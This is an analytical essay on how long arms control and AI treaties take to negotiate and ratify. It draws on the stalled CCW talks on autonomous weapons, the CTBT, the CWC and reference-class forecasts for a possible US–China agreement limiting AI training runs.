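Autonomous weapons can choose and attack a target without a person making the final decision. The CCW's parties agreed in November 2013 to discuss them, held informal meetings from 2014, and set up a formal expert group that first met in 2017. None of these steps included a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Most of the 128 parties wanted to change that at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes *Guardian* reporting, puts the number pushing for new law at more than 100. Under one proposal, states would have negotiated a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states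 wanted to finish within a year.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the wording through the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the plan became a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Overnight, supporters of a treaty conceded on its legal form and offered an instrument with some binding and some non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the text still provided for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three both phrases had been removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without settling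 whether it will be binding.

Governments and campaigners disagree about how much this result achieved. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). According to a Swissinfo report in the same article, the United States was among the opponents of a specific mandate. Løvold thinks the result gives the United States and Russia a veto over any later move towards binding rules, and concludes that states wanting such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

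The main obstacle in the CCW is that its parties haven't settled whether they are writing a binding treaty, and either Russia or the United States can keep that question open for as long as it likes. The word "elaborate" matters less, since the Council of Europe used the same verb when it told a committee to write its AI convention. That committee knew from the start that the treaty would be binding, and it finished in less than two years. A list of durations should therefore record the CCW talks as "no treaty after thirteen years", and treat the BWC's unfinished protocol the same way.

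The complexity of AI alone does not explain the diplomats' difficulties, because a government that rejects the word "negotiate" is not doing so for lack of time to understand the technology. Delegations also disagreed on the real legal question of whether new rules were needed or existing humanitarian law was enough.

### An AI convention in under two years

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It began studying a possible AI treaty in December 2019, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, and a first committee delivered a paper on possible contents two years later. A second committee first met in April 2022. On 30 June that year, ministers told it "to proceed speedily" with a legally binding instrument, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025) and a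 companion page. The committee finished drafting in March 2024, and ministers adopted the convention on 17 May.

Most of the negotiators were governments that already shared a body of law. Russia had lost its membership of the Council of Europe in March 2022, after invading Ukraine, and China did not take part. Eleven non-member states did, including the United States, Japan and Canada, according to the official commentary (Council of Europe, 2024). The drafters did not have to negotiate their own definition of an AI system because they took it from one that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had revised in November 2023.

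Above all, the Council of Europe's AI convention required little that was new. According to its commentary, no provision is meant to create new human rights obligations. The convention applies existing ones to AI, and each party may do this through laws it already has. It excludes national defence and, with some qualifications, national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of what AI companies do with a model before release therefore falls outside it. A party must address the risks from private companies but can choose whether to apply the convention's own obligations to them. Norway and the European Union have declared that they will, while Ukraine has opted for other measures. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova traces the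 treatment of public and private bodies to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

Even this modest convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, which the European Union made on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so all three member ratifications are still missing. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the wait since then is already longer than the time ministers gave the committee to write it.

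### Which explanations hold up

The next table compares the nine cases on the features that people most often use to explain speed.

| Agreement | States negotiating | Could one state block? | Earlier texts | Recent shock | Depth of obligation | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC | About 40 | Yes | Few at first | Iraqi chemical attacks | Deep, with inspections | Joined |
| CTBT | About 40, later 60 | Yes, until the UN vote | Many | French and Chinese tests | Deep, with inspections | Most signed, India did not |
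| NPT | 17 | The superpowers could in practice | US and Soviet drafts | Chinese test | Deep for non-nuclear states | France and China joined late |
| Autonomous weapons | 128 | Yes | Expert reports | Battlefield use | Undecided | Still in the talks |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 3 | Yes | 1962 draft | Cuban missile crisis | Narrow, no inspections | France and China stayed out |
| Nuclear accident conventions | About 60 | Not formally | Guidelines | Chernobyl | Light | Joined |
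| Landmine treaty | Almost 90 | No | Weaker CCW rules | No single event | Full ban, light checks | US, Russia and China stayed out |
| Cluster munition treaty | 107 | No | Landmine treaty | Lebanon war | Broad ban, light checks | US, Russia and China stayed out |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 57 and the EU | Not formally | OECD and others | None at the start | Light | US signed, China absent |

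The number of states explains little about how long a treaty takes to negotiate. Three governments failed to agree on a complete test ban from 1958 to 1963 and again from 1977 to 1980, while 107 finished the cluster munition treaty in fifteen months. Small groups can meet and draft more easily, but that speeds up negotiation only if their members want the same thing.

The consensus rule is a more plausible cause of delay, since it lets one state hold up all the others, but it adds little time when no state objects strongly. It stopped the autonomous weapons mandate and would have stopped the CTBT. But in December 2002 the CCW's parties agreed, under the same rule, to negotiate on unexploded shells and bombs left behind after wars, and they adopted a binding protocol less than a year later. The protocol required little that the major powers minded doing, and the United States, Russia and China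 all joined. (The *Guardian*'s statement, which Bot Mutiny repeats, that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years is right only if cleaning up after weapons doesn't count.)

Having an earlier draft shortens the final negotiations but doesn't make them start sooner. The 1962 draft of the limited test ban sat unused for almost a year because Moscow did not want it, and the United States rejected a long and detailed draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. This is a mild argument for drafting an AI treaty early, since a text that seems pointless now could save months if governments change their minds.

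Shocks are even less dependable. Iraq killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with chemical weapons at Halabja in March 1988, but negotiating the CWC took more than four more years. The Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011 is a closer match for Chernobyl. Switzerland proposed strengthening the Convention on Nuclear Safety afterward, but the United States and Russia were among those opposed, and in February 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration. A plan that waits for an AI disaster to speed up diplomacy would be relying on a response like the one to Chernobyl in 1986, which did not recur after Fukushima.

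The depth of the obligation fits the record best, though not perfectly. Every treaty in the table that provided for inspections took at least two and a half years from its late start. The exception is New START, which is not in the table. It limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and provided for inspections, yet the two countries negotiated it in about a year, in 2009 and 2010. They had an earlier treaty to work from, decades of experience in inspecting each other, and presidents who both wanted a deal. The United States and China have no such history with AI. A light obligation doesn't guarantee speed either, since Russia would not agree even to negotiate a partly non-binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

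The remaining difference between the fast and slow cases is whether every state able to stop the agreement already wanted it, or the others were prepared to go ahead without those that did not. This explanation fits all nine cases, but it is close to circular if the only evidence that a state wanted a treaty is that it later agreed to one. Some governments reveal their position beforehand. Nixon had given up biological weapons before the BWC talks made progress, most nuclear powers had stopped testing before 1994, and Khrushchev announced his terms two weeks before the Moscow talks. Such signs are a better guide to timing than the number of years already spent negotiating.

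### Rough ranges for an AI treaty

The cases suggest that negotiation time depends on the kind of agreement. If the main AI powers already agree and want something narrow, such as a duty to warn each other about serious incidents, negotiating a text could take from a few weeks to a year. If willing states negotiate without the objectors, they need one to two years, after perhaps three years of preparation. A treaty that puts inspectors in US and Chinese data centres looks more like the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it would take about five years after both governments accept inspections in principle.

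Past cases do not reliably predict how long that acceptance will take. It took seven years for chemical weapons and has still not happened for the BWC. It could also come quickly, because it depends on decisions by a few governments, and the Soviet Union reversed its position on the limited test ban within a year.

These ranges come from a handful of famous negotiations. People remember treaties that were unusually quick or slow, so the ordinary ones are probably missing.

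## Checking the estimate against many treaties

Forecasters usually correct for relying on famous cases by using a reference class, a group of past cases from which they estimate how long a new one will take. They choose the cases by a rule, such as "every multilateral agreement since 1945", so an obscure agreement counts as much as a famous one. They start from the group's average and adjust for whatever is unusual about the new case.

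Without such a rule, the choice of cases can determine the answer. Bennett writes that most arms control agreements are "decades in the making", but the ten treaties behind that research were chosen partly because many states had ratified them, complied with them and reduced harm by doing so. Choosing treaties this way is sensible for learning what makes them succeed, but it can't show how long an ordinary negotiation takes. Bennett's "decades" also include the preparation before talks begin.

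There have also been too few global trade rounds to generalise from, so *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012) examined 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. It found that talks lasted longer when more countries took part. The nine arms control cases compared earlier show no such pattern, but nine cases are too few to rule it out.

### What predicts the length of talks

*International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli, 2006) introduced a database of 170 agreements on several subjects. Scholars then knew very little about how states bargain over such agreements, because nobody had collected data on a large number of negotiations. The database records how long each negotiation lasted, how many states took part and who made the first proposal.

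In *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, Simonelli (2011) timed 168 negotiations from the first written proposal to signature. Oliver Guest, who later used the data for a forecast about AI, gives an average of 2.9 years for multilateral agreements since 1945 and 3.2 years for security agreements that a great power proposed. Compared with these averages, the BWC's 2.8 or 3.7 years was ordinary.

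The CTBT's starting date is harder to set because it depends on whether Nehru's 1954 appeal counts as a first proposal. A large sample reduces the effect of such judgments but doesn't eliminate it. In a sample of 168, moving the CTBT's start from 1994 to 1954 would lengthen the average by almost three months.

Simonelli tested whether the length of talks depended on the number of states, the intended duration of the agreement, or the involvement of international and non-governmental organisations. The main finding was that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer, but talks on other subjects were shorter. The Council of Europe's AI convention fits this pattern, since it began inside an international organisation, left out national defence and was negotiated quickly. Talks on limiting military AI might take longer if a UN body proposed them.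 However, the organisation may not be the cause of the delay, because it may step in on security matters when the major powers don't want to, and their reluctance would slow the talks whoever made the proposal.

In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) took a random sample of agreements on different subjects and found that those without a fixed end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. They attribute this to states holding out for better terms when they expect to live with them for longer. Negotiators can therefore save time by agreeing to a limited term, but the agreement may not last.

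New START was quick to negotiate, but its term was only ten years, which the United States and Russia could extend once by five. It expired in February 2026 with no successor. The NPT turned out better, since its parties first agreed to 25 years and made it permanent when the term ran out. States may also put end dates on treaties whose subjects were already easier to negotiate, so adding one to an AI treaty would not necessarily halve the length of the talks.

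### A forecast for the United States and China

Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, made his forecast in 2023. It was about an agreement by governments and companies not to carry out training runs likely to produce powerful AI that its developers could not control. Officials would identify risky runs by signs such as their size, and check compliance through mechanisms on the chips and on-site inspections. Guest thought the most likely route was for the United States and its allies to agree informally on what they wanted, and then negotiate with China.

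He weighted five reference classes by how relevant he thought each was. In the table, each class's contribution is its average multiplied by its weight.

| Reference class | What the clock measures | Average (years) | Weight | Contribution (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | Formal talks to signature | 3.4 | 10% | 0.34 |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapon | Formal talks to signature | 3.9 | 20% | 0.78 |
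| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | Joining the NPT to safeguards in force | 9.4 | 20% | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 2.9 | 20% | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements that a great power proposed | First written proposal to signature | 3.2 | 30% | 0.96 |
| Weighted average | | | 100% | 4.54 |

Safeguards agreements, the contracts under which the IAEA carries out its NPT inspections, have a fifth of the weight but supply about two fifths of the total. Guest started counting once a state had joined the treaty and stopped when the safeguards took legal effect. This measures how long states take to carry out a duty they have accepted, not how long they take to negotiate a new treaty. The other classes contribute 2.66 years on 80 percent of the weight, so the average without safeguards agreements is 3.3 years.

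With safeguards removed, the choice of weights hardly matters, because the remaining averages all lie between 2.9 and 3.9 years. Guest points out that these results seem less spread out than they are because the classes share members. The great-power agreements are a subset of the multilateral ones, and SALT I, the first American-Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, appears in both nuclear classes. Guest also regards it as a limitation that his data leave out progress made before formal talks.

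Guest's final estimate was four years, with a 90 percent chance of between two and eight. He counted from what he calls a risk awareness moment, when fear of extreme AI risks is strong enough to make drastic measures politically possible, to signature. He expected talks to open within months of that moment.

Guest went below 4.5 years mainly because he expected frightened leaders to want to move fast. He added that language models might help negotiators find compromises and that researchers could do some of the preparation in advance. He also saw reasons a treaty could take longer. He thought AI was somewhat harder to verify than many of the weapons in his reference classes, and he noted that international agreements seem to have become rarer since the Cold War. Leaders might also deliberately delay while they learned which safety measures work.

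These adjustments took half a year off the average, and would reduce the 3.3 years without safeguards to a little under three. That is probably too short for the agreement Guest had in mind, because the broad multilateral classes include many agreements that never involved inspectors. The CWC's negotiators needed five years after the superpowers had accepted inspections in principle, and Guest's four years would also have to cover the time needed to reach that acceptance. Four years is a reasonable middle estimate if fear speeds governments up, and optimistic if it doesn't.

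Guest's estimate of how long talks would take also applies only to negotiations serious enough to succeed eventually unless a catastrophe came first. He thought such negotiations about 40 percent likely, even after a risk awareness moment in both the United States and China and a determined campaign for an agreement. He reached this figure by multiplying a 60 percent chance that the United States and some allies would agree on what to seek by a 70 percent chance that serious talks with China would follow. Both numbers were personal judgments, because he could find no good data on how often proposed agreements come about.

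### The talks that produced nothing

Averages like Simonelli's cover only concluded agreements, so they leave out talks that collapsed or remain unfinished, such as those on the BWC protocol and autonomous weapons. Recent negotiations also skew the averages, because those that began shortly before the data end can appear only if they finished quickly.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose ten sets of talks begin on the same day. Six produce agreements, after 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6 years, and the other four are still going after 8 years. A list of concluded agreements would include only those six, which took 3 years on average. Four of the six finished within three years, so a government opening new talks might think it had a two-thirds chance of doing the same. But only four of all ten sets of talks finished in that time, so the chance was 40 percent.

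The average for all ten talks is unknown while four continue, but it must be at least 5 years, because the ten have already taken 50 years in total. Statisticians often divide that total by the number of successes, here six, which gives one agreement for every 8.3 years of talks. This would be the expected wait if talks were equally likely to succeed in any year. That assumption is crude, but this method uses the evidence better than leaving out the four slowest cases.

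If the four talks had collapsed for good, an average waiting time could not describe them. A forecaster would need two numbers: the chance that talks succeed and how long successful talks take. Guest's forecast has this form. It gives serious talks a 40 percent chance and a length of four years.

Data on failed negotiations exist for trade. For *Choosing not to conclude* (2021), Konken searched press releases, archived government websites and leaked diplomatic cables for every attempt by the United States or Canada to negotiate a preferential trade agreement between 1980 and 2020. Earlier studies had looked only at agreements that governments concluded. Konken found 68 attempts, of which 35 had succeeded, 31 had failed and two were still under way. Konken counted an attempt as a failure if the parties had not met for at least 18 months and had no recorded plan to meet in the following year.

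The failed attempts lasted 36.6 months on average, against 21.8 months for the other attempts. Canada negotiated with four Central American countries for 113 months before it gave up and pursued an agreement with Honduras alone. All 68 attempts together took 1,942 months, or about 55 months of talks for each agreement concluded. Counting only the successes would suggest less than two years per agreement, instead of more than four and a half. Investment treaties have a better record, though *Lessons from Failed BITs and PTAs* (Konken and Lee, 2020) found that about a third of American and Canadian attempts had failed.

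Many of the trade talks failed when a new leader took office and lost interest in a predecessor's project. An AI negotiation of the length Guest expects would span at least one American presidential election. Konken also found that talks almost always failed before there was a treaty to ratify, perhaps because governments abandon a text they don't expect to get approved at home. A record of rejected treaties would therefore leave out nearly all the failures.

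Failure rates for trade agreements can't simply be applied to arms control, because states have more to fear from a bad arms agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states do most of their arming without agreed limits because transparency conflicts with security. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its word, but they may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit. When no level of inspection satisfies both sides, they can't reach a deal, however long they negotiate.

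Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which governments could count by ordinary spying. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

If Coe and Vaynman are right, the missing agreements are mostly those that would have needed intrusive inspections. A treaty that put inspectors in data centres would be more like them than like the average concluded agreement, so it would probably take longer than historical averages suggest and have a higher risk of failing completely.

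A better estimate of that risk may be possible. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* describes a dataset by Kreps as covering all arms control agreements proposed since 1945, with any dates of signature and entry into force. Such a dataset would let researchers calculate a failure rate for arms control itself, which is close to what Guest was looking for. The rate still could not include ideas that officials dropped before proposing them, and Konken considers the full number of those unknowable.

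### Fewer agreements with inspectors

Most of the evidence behind these averages is also old. Wan and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how states check compliance. Some agreements let inspectors or another outside body verify what a state reports, while others rely only on states reporting on themselves or consulting when a concern arises. The largest group, nearly 40 percent, has no oversight at all. An average over all arms control agreements therefore includes many that didn't require states to agree on verification, which is often the hardest part of the negotiation.

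States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, or about one every seven months. They concluded none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START, an average of one a decade over the two decades.

The exact counts deserve some caution. Wan and colleagues produced their analysis at a two-day event in April 2026, where the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University brought about sixty people together to work with its database. They describe the SALT agreements of the 1970s as part of a great era of independent inspection, although the two sides checked those agreements with their own satellites. The count of zero for the 2000s is also debatable, because a 2006 treaty that bans nuclear weapons from Central Asia requires its members to accept IAEA inspections. However, reclassifying a few treaties would not change the overall decline.

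One possible cause of the decline is that states made fewer attempts because the CWC and the nuclear agreements already covered the weapons that worried them most. In that case, the decline would be weak evidence about AI, which no such treaty covers. But states also tried and failed, as with the BWC protocol and the proposed treaty on fissile material.

Wan and colleagues think verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable, and that the opportunity closed after the 1990s. Coe and Vaynman argue that good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary, and Bennett likewise found that trust helps but is not essential. The disagreement matters for AI because the United States and China have little trust in each other. If lack of trust is the obstacle, an AI treaty has to wait for relations to improve. But if the two countries are instead worried about what inspectors might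 see, engineers could help by designing checks that reveal less.

Two agreements in twenty years are too few to show whether successful talks now take longer than they used to, so the old averages remain usable for the length of negotiations that succeed. The years since 2000 are a better guide than the 1990s to the chance of success. Guest treated the growing rarity of agreements as a small reason to expect slower talks, but it is a stronger reason to doubt his 40 percent figure.

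## From signature to legal force

The forecasts and averages so far cover only the time until negotiators settle a text or governments sign it. The further wait before the treaty binds anyone depends largely on its entry-into-force clause, which sets how many states, or which ones, must ratify it first.

### What the clauses required

The table compares how long eight treaties took to enter into force after opening for signature. The last column shows which major states had joined by the day each treaty entered into force.

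| Treaty | Ratifications required | Opened | In force | Years | Major states on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | The three original parties | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | 0.2 | US, Soviet Union and Britain, but not France |
| NPT | The same three, plus 40 others | July 1968 | Mar 1970 | 1.7 | US, Soviet Union and Britain, but not France or China |
| BWC | 22, including the same three | Apr 1972 | Mar 1975 | 3.0 | US, Soviet Union and Britain, but not France or China |
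| CWC | Any 65, then 180 days, and at least two years after opening | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | 4.3 | US and China, but not Russia |
| Landmine treaty | Any 40 | Dec 1997 | Mar 1999 | 1.2 | Not the US, Russia or China |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Any 50 | June 2013 | Dec 2014 | 1.6 | Not the US, Russia or China |
| Nuclear ban treaty | Any 50 | Sept 2017 | Jan 2021 | 3.3 | No nuclear-armed state |
| CTBT | All 44 on a list | Sept 1996 | Not in force | 30.2 so far | |

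The seven treaties that have entered into force did so a median of 1.7 years after signature. Including the CTBT, which is not yet in force, as a wait of more than thirty years raises the median to 2.3 years. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five ratifications and still does not have them, so a low threshold does not guarantee a short wait.

Part of the delay can be deliberate, and negotiators in a hurry can make that part shorter. The CWC's negotiators added a 180-day wait after the last required ratification to give governments time to prepare for inspections. The landmine treaty had its 40 ratifications after nine and a half months, but its terms then required a wait of more than five months.

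When a treaty's entry-into-force clause names particular governments, the treaty usually takes effect once they have all ratified it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, the NPT and the BWC each took effect on the day the last of the three named governments deposited its ratification. The US Senate had to approve all three treaties. It approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty seven weeks after the signing, but took more than two years to approve the BWC.

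### Why the test ban names 44 states

The CTBT enters into force 180 days after all 44 states in its second annex have ratified it. The annex, as reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), lists the states that belonged to the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996, took part in its 1996 session, and appeared in IAEA tables of countries with power or research reactors. Having a reactor served as a rough sign that a country might be able to build a bomb.

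Britain, China and Russia did not want to give up testing for good while India, Israel and Pakistan remained free to test. The reactor condition covered all three without singling them out. It also covered Bangladesh and what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had research reactors but were not suspected of wanting the bomb. India objected to this clause, which put pressure on it to join, and announced in June 1996 that it would not sign. The other negotiators kept the clause. Patricia Lewis, a former director of UNIDIR, writes in the foreword to Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009) that states believed they could not agree on the treaty without it. If they were right, they might not have agreed on a CTBT text in 1996 with a more lenient clause.

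President Clinton signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. He sent it to the Senate in 1997, but Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, would not take it up until the Senate had dealt with other agreements. The Republican leadership eventually scheduled a vote at short notice. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against, leaving it 19 votes short of the two thirds it needed. Opponents doubted that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing them, or detect small secret tests by other countries.

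No president has asked the Senate to vote again. According to the Arms Control Association, Barack Obama promised in 2009 to seek its approval "immediately and aggressively" but did not follow through. In 2012 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the country could maintain its arsenal without testing. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the first Trump administration nevertheless ruled out seeking ratification, according to Carlson (2019).

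Russia ratified the CTBT in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Duma, the lower house of its parliament, voted unanimously for the withdrawal in October, and its chairman complained that the United States had failed to ratify for 23 years. President Vladimir Putin completed the withdrawal in November. Russia remains a signatory, but the number of listed states that have ratified fell from 36 to 35. The most recent listed state to ratify was Indonesia, in 2012. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify on 7 July 2026, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). Tonga is not on the list, so its ratification did not bring entry into force any closer.

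The treaty's position has since become more precarious. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020, which China denies. The CTBTO's instruments recorded two very small seismic events that day, but the organisation could not tell what caused them. Its network can identify nuclear tests with a force of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far weaker. A site inspection might have helped, but no state can request one until the treaty is in force. In August the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any new test could set off an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

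Although the CTBT is not in force, it has probably had some effect. Since it opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons, and none of them has signed it. Carlson argues that the core ban already has legal weight because signatories must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT declared in 2016 that a nuclear test would do that. But most of them had stopped testing before the treaty opened for signature, so other motives may explain much of their restraint.

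This interim duty also becomes less secure as the wait grows. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory can end the duty by making clear that it will not join. For states that have ratified, the duty applies only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed". After thirty years, a government that wanted to test could argue that the delay has become undue.

### Starting soon or starting with the states that matter

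The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the nuclear ban treaty in the table, has the opposite problem. It needed ratification by any 50 states to enter into force, which took little more than three years, but no state with nuclear weapons has signed or joined it. By November 2026 it had 101 parties and signatories, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). The Monitor also compared how quickly states joined five treaties on weapons of mass destruction in their first ten years, and the nuclear ban treaty has attracted fewer ratifications than the CTBT had at the same age. Yet the nuclear ban treaty is in force and the CTBT is not, although the CTBT had 148 ratifications by the end of 2008, more than twice the number that brought the CWC into force.

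A long list is risky even when every state on it is likely to ratify. Suppose each listed state has a 95 percent chance of ratifying within ten years and decides independently of the others. The chance that all of them ratify in that time is about 86 percent with three states, but only about 10 percent with 44. Real governments influence one another's decisions. American ratification would probably make China's more likely, which improves the odds of getting both, but each can also use the other's absence as an excuse not to ratify. The example also assumes that every state is likely to ratify, whereas the CTBT's list included a state that had already refused.

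The CWC's negotiators did not require any particular state to ratify before the treaty took effect, but they put states that stayed out at a disadvantage. Hungary's ratification on 31 October 1996 was the 65th, so the treaty would enter into force on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States had joined. Outside the treaty, the United States would have had no seat on the OPCW's governing council and no Americans among its inspectors, and its chemical companies would have faced restrictions on trade with the treaty's parties. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it entered into force. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, ratified in November 1997.

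Under a clause like the CTBT's, the United States or Russia could have kept the CWC from entering into force by not ratifying it. But a deadline only pressures governments that would lose something by being left out. The nuclear ban treaty's entry into force put little pressure on the nuclear-armed states because they did not want to join.

Negotiators can also set a demanding condition for entry into force but let states waive it, so that willing states can start early while cautious ones wait for the rest. The 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America set several conditions, including ratification by every state in the region, but let each state waive them for itself. Most did, and by 1969 the treaty was in force among the first of them. Brazil and Chile ratified without the waiver, and the treaty did not bind them until 1994.

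The CTBT's supporters could try to add something similar now. Carlson sets out several options, including amending the entry-into-force clause, copying the text into a new treaty with an easier clause, and having the states that have ratified declare the treaty in force among themselves, but warns that such a step could divide the treaty's supporters. Carlson recommends proceeding by consensus or through voluntary measures. The treaty provides only for conferences at which ratifying states decide, by consensus, how to speed up ratification.

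For an AI treaty that limits the training of the most capable models, the best entry-into-force clause would probably require ratification by the United States, China and a modest number of other states, without naming the others. If either the United States or China stayed out, the treaty would restrain one side's companies while leaving their main competitors free, or miss the leading companies altogether. Naming more states would give each of them a veto over the treaty's entry into force. A list of countries with large AI data centres might also be wrong within a few years, and the CTBT's list still reflects reactor tables from 1995 and 1996. The three treaties that named only the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom took between two months and three years to enter into force. That is a reasonable range for an AI treaty that both governments still want after signing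 it, but there is no upper limit if one of them changes its mind.

### Does the design of a treaty affect ratification?

*Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, was also presented at the Alva Myrdal Centre's 2026 research event. It uses the same 128 agreements to study the ratification gap, the share of signatories that have not ratified. It found gaps of 25 percent for the Arms Trade Treaty, 27 percent for the Outer Space Treaty and 28 percent for the nuclear ban treaty. The large gaps were concentrated in a handful of agreements.

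The team then tested whether a treaty's design predicted its gap. They looked at the number of verification mechanisms (a rough measure of how intrusive a treaty is), whether it had procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether it was between two states or many. None of these features had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, which the team thinks may be because credible checks build confidence. On its face, this is encouraging for an AI treaty with inspections, since it suggests that demanding terms do not put states off ratifying.

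But a result that is not statistically significant can mean that there is no effect, or that the data are too thin to detect one. Most agreements here have small gaps, so the result depends heavily on the few with large ones. Some figures are also uncertain. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that more recent UN records differ from their database, and the newer figures would reduce the gap to about 17 percent for the Arms Trade Treaty and 22 percent for the nuclear ban treaty. Their database also includes the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, with a gap of 100 percent, although its negotiators deliberately made it a political agreement that needed no ratification.

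A treaty's design may also matter before signature. Governments that dislike inspections can refuse to sign, weaken the text during negotiations or, as in the failed trade talks, abandon the negotiations before there is a treaty. None of these responses would show up in the time between signature and legal force.

The gap is also a poor measure of delay. It counts a state that ratified after six months the same as one that took twenty years, and Tonga the same as the United States. In March 2026 only nine of the CTBT's 187 signatories had not ratified, a gap of about 5 percent. By this measure the CTBT is far more successful than the nuclear ban treaty, yet only the ban treaty is in force. The treaties' entry-into-force clauses explain that difference, but the team did not test this feature.

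Since design explained so little, Andersson Sundén and colleagues turned to domestic politics, citing earlier research and cases such as the Senate's rejection of the CTBT. They did not test this explanation with their data, though it fits the American record well. They also point out that a long wait gives governments time to change. In April 2019 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw its signature from the Arms Trade Treaty, which it had never ratified. For China, they think strategic calculation and bargaining between ministries and the military are more likely causes. They are cautious about applying their result to AI because companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with looser rules.

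### Applying a treaty before it is in force

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows states to apply a treaty provisionally if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states otherwise agree. The *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, explains that provisional application normally creates a binding obligation and that a state that breaks it is legally responsible. Provisional application can begin within days of signature. Britain and the European Union signed their trade agreement on 30 December 2020 and applied it from 1 January 2021. The landmine treaty and the Arms Trade Treaty let states apply certain provisions early.

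In 2013 Syria offered to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) before the treaty became binding on it. In August a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and the United States had threatened to bomb Syrian government targets. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. On 12 September Syria notified the UN Secretary-General that it intended to apply the CWC provisionally, according to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2013). It acceded on 14 September, the day the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for destroying the weapons. The treaty became binding on Syria on 14 October, after the usual 30-day wait. By then, inspectors who had arrived in Damascus on 1 October were already overseeing the destruction of equipment.

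The legal basis was weak because the CWC has no clause on provisional application and its negotiators never discussed one. The International Law Commission holds that when a treaty has no such clause, the other states must expressly accept a declaration like Syria's, but the CWC's parties only refrained from objecting. In *Provisional Application of Treaties and Other Topics*, Murphy (2021) therefore thinks Syria's step is better understood as a unilateral promise that bound Syria but gave it no rights against the other parties. A government could make a similar promise about AI without waiting for other governments.

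Provisional application saved about a month at most, since Syria was joining a treaty that had been in force for sixteen years and already had inspectors. The American threat and Russia's pressure on its ally also did much to speed up the process. Syria's quick entry did not secure full compliance, as OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again after the country joined.

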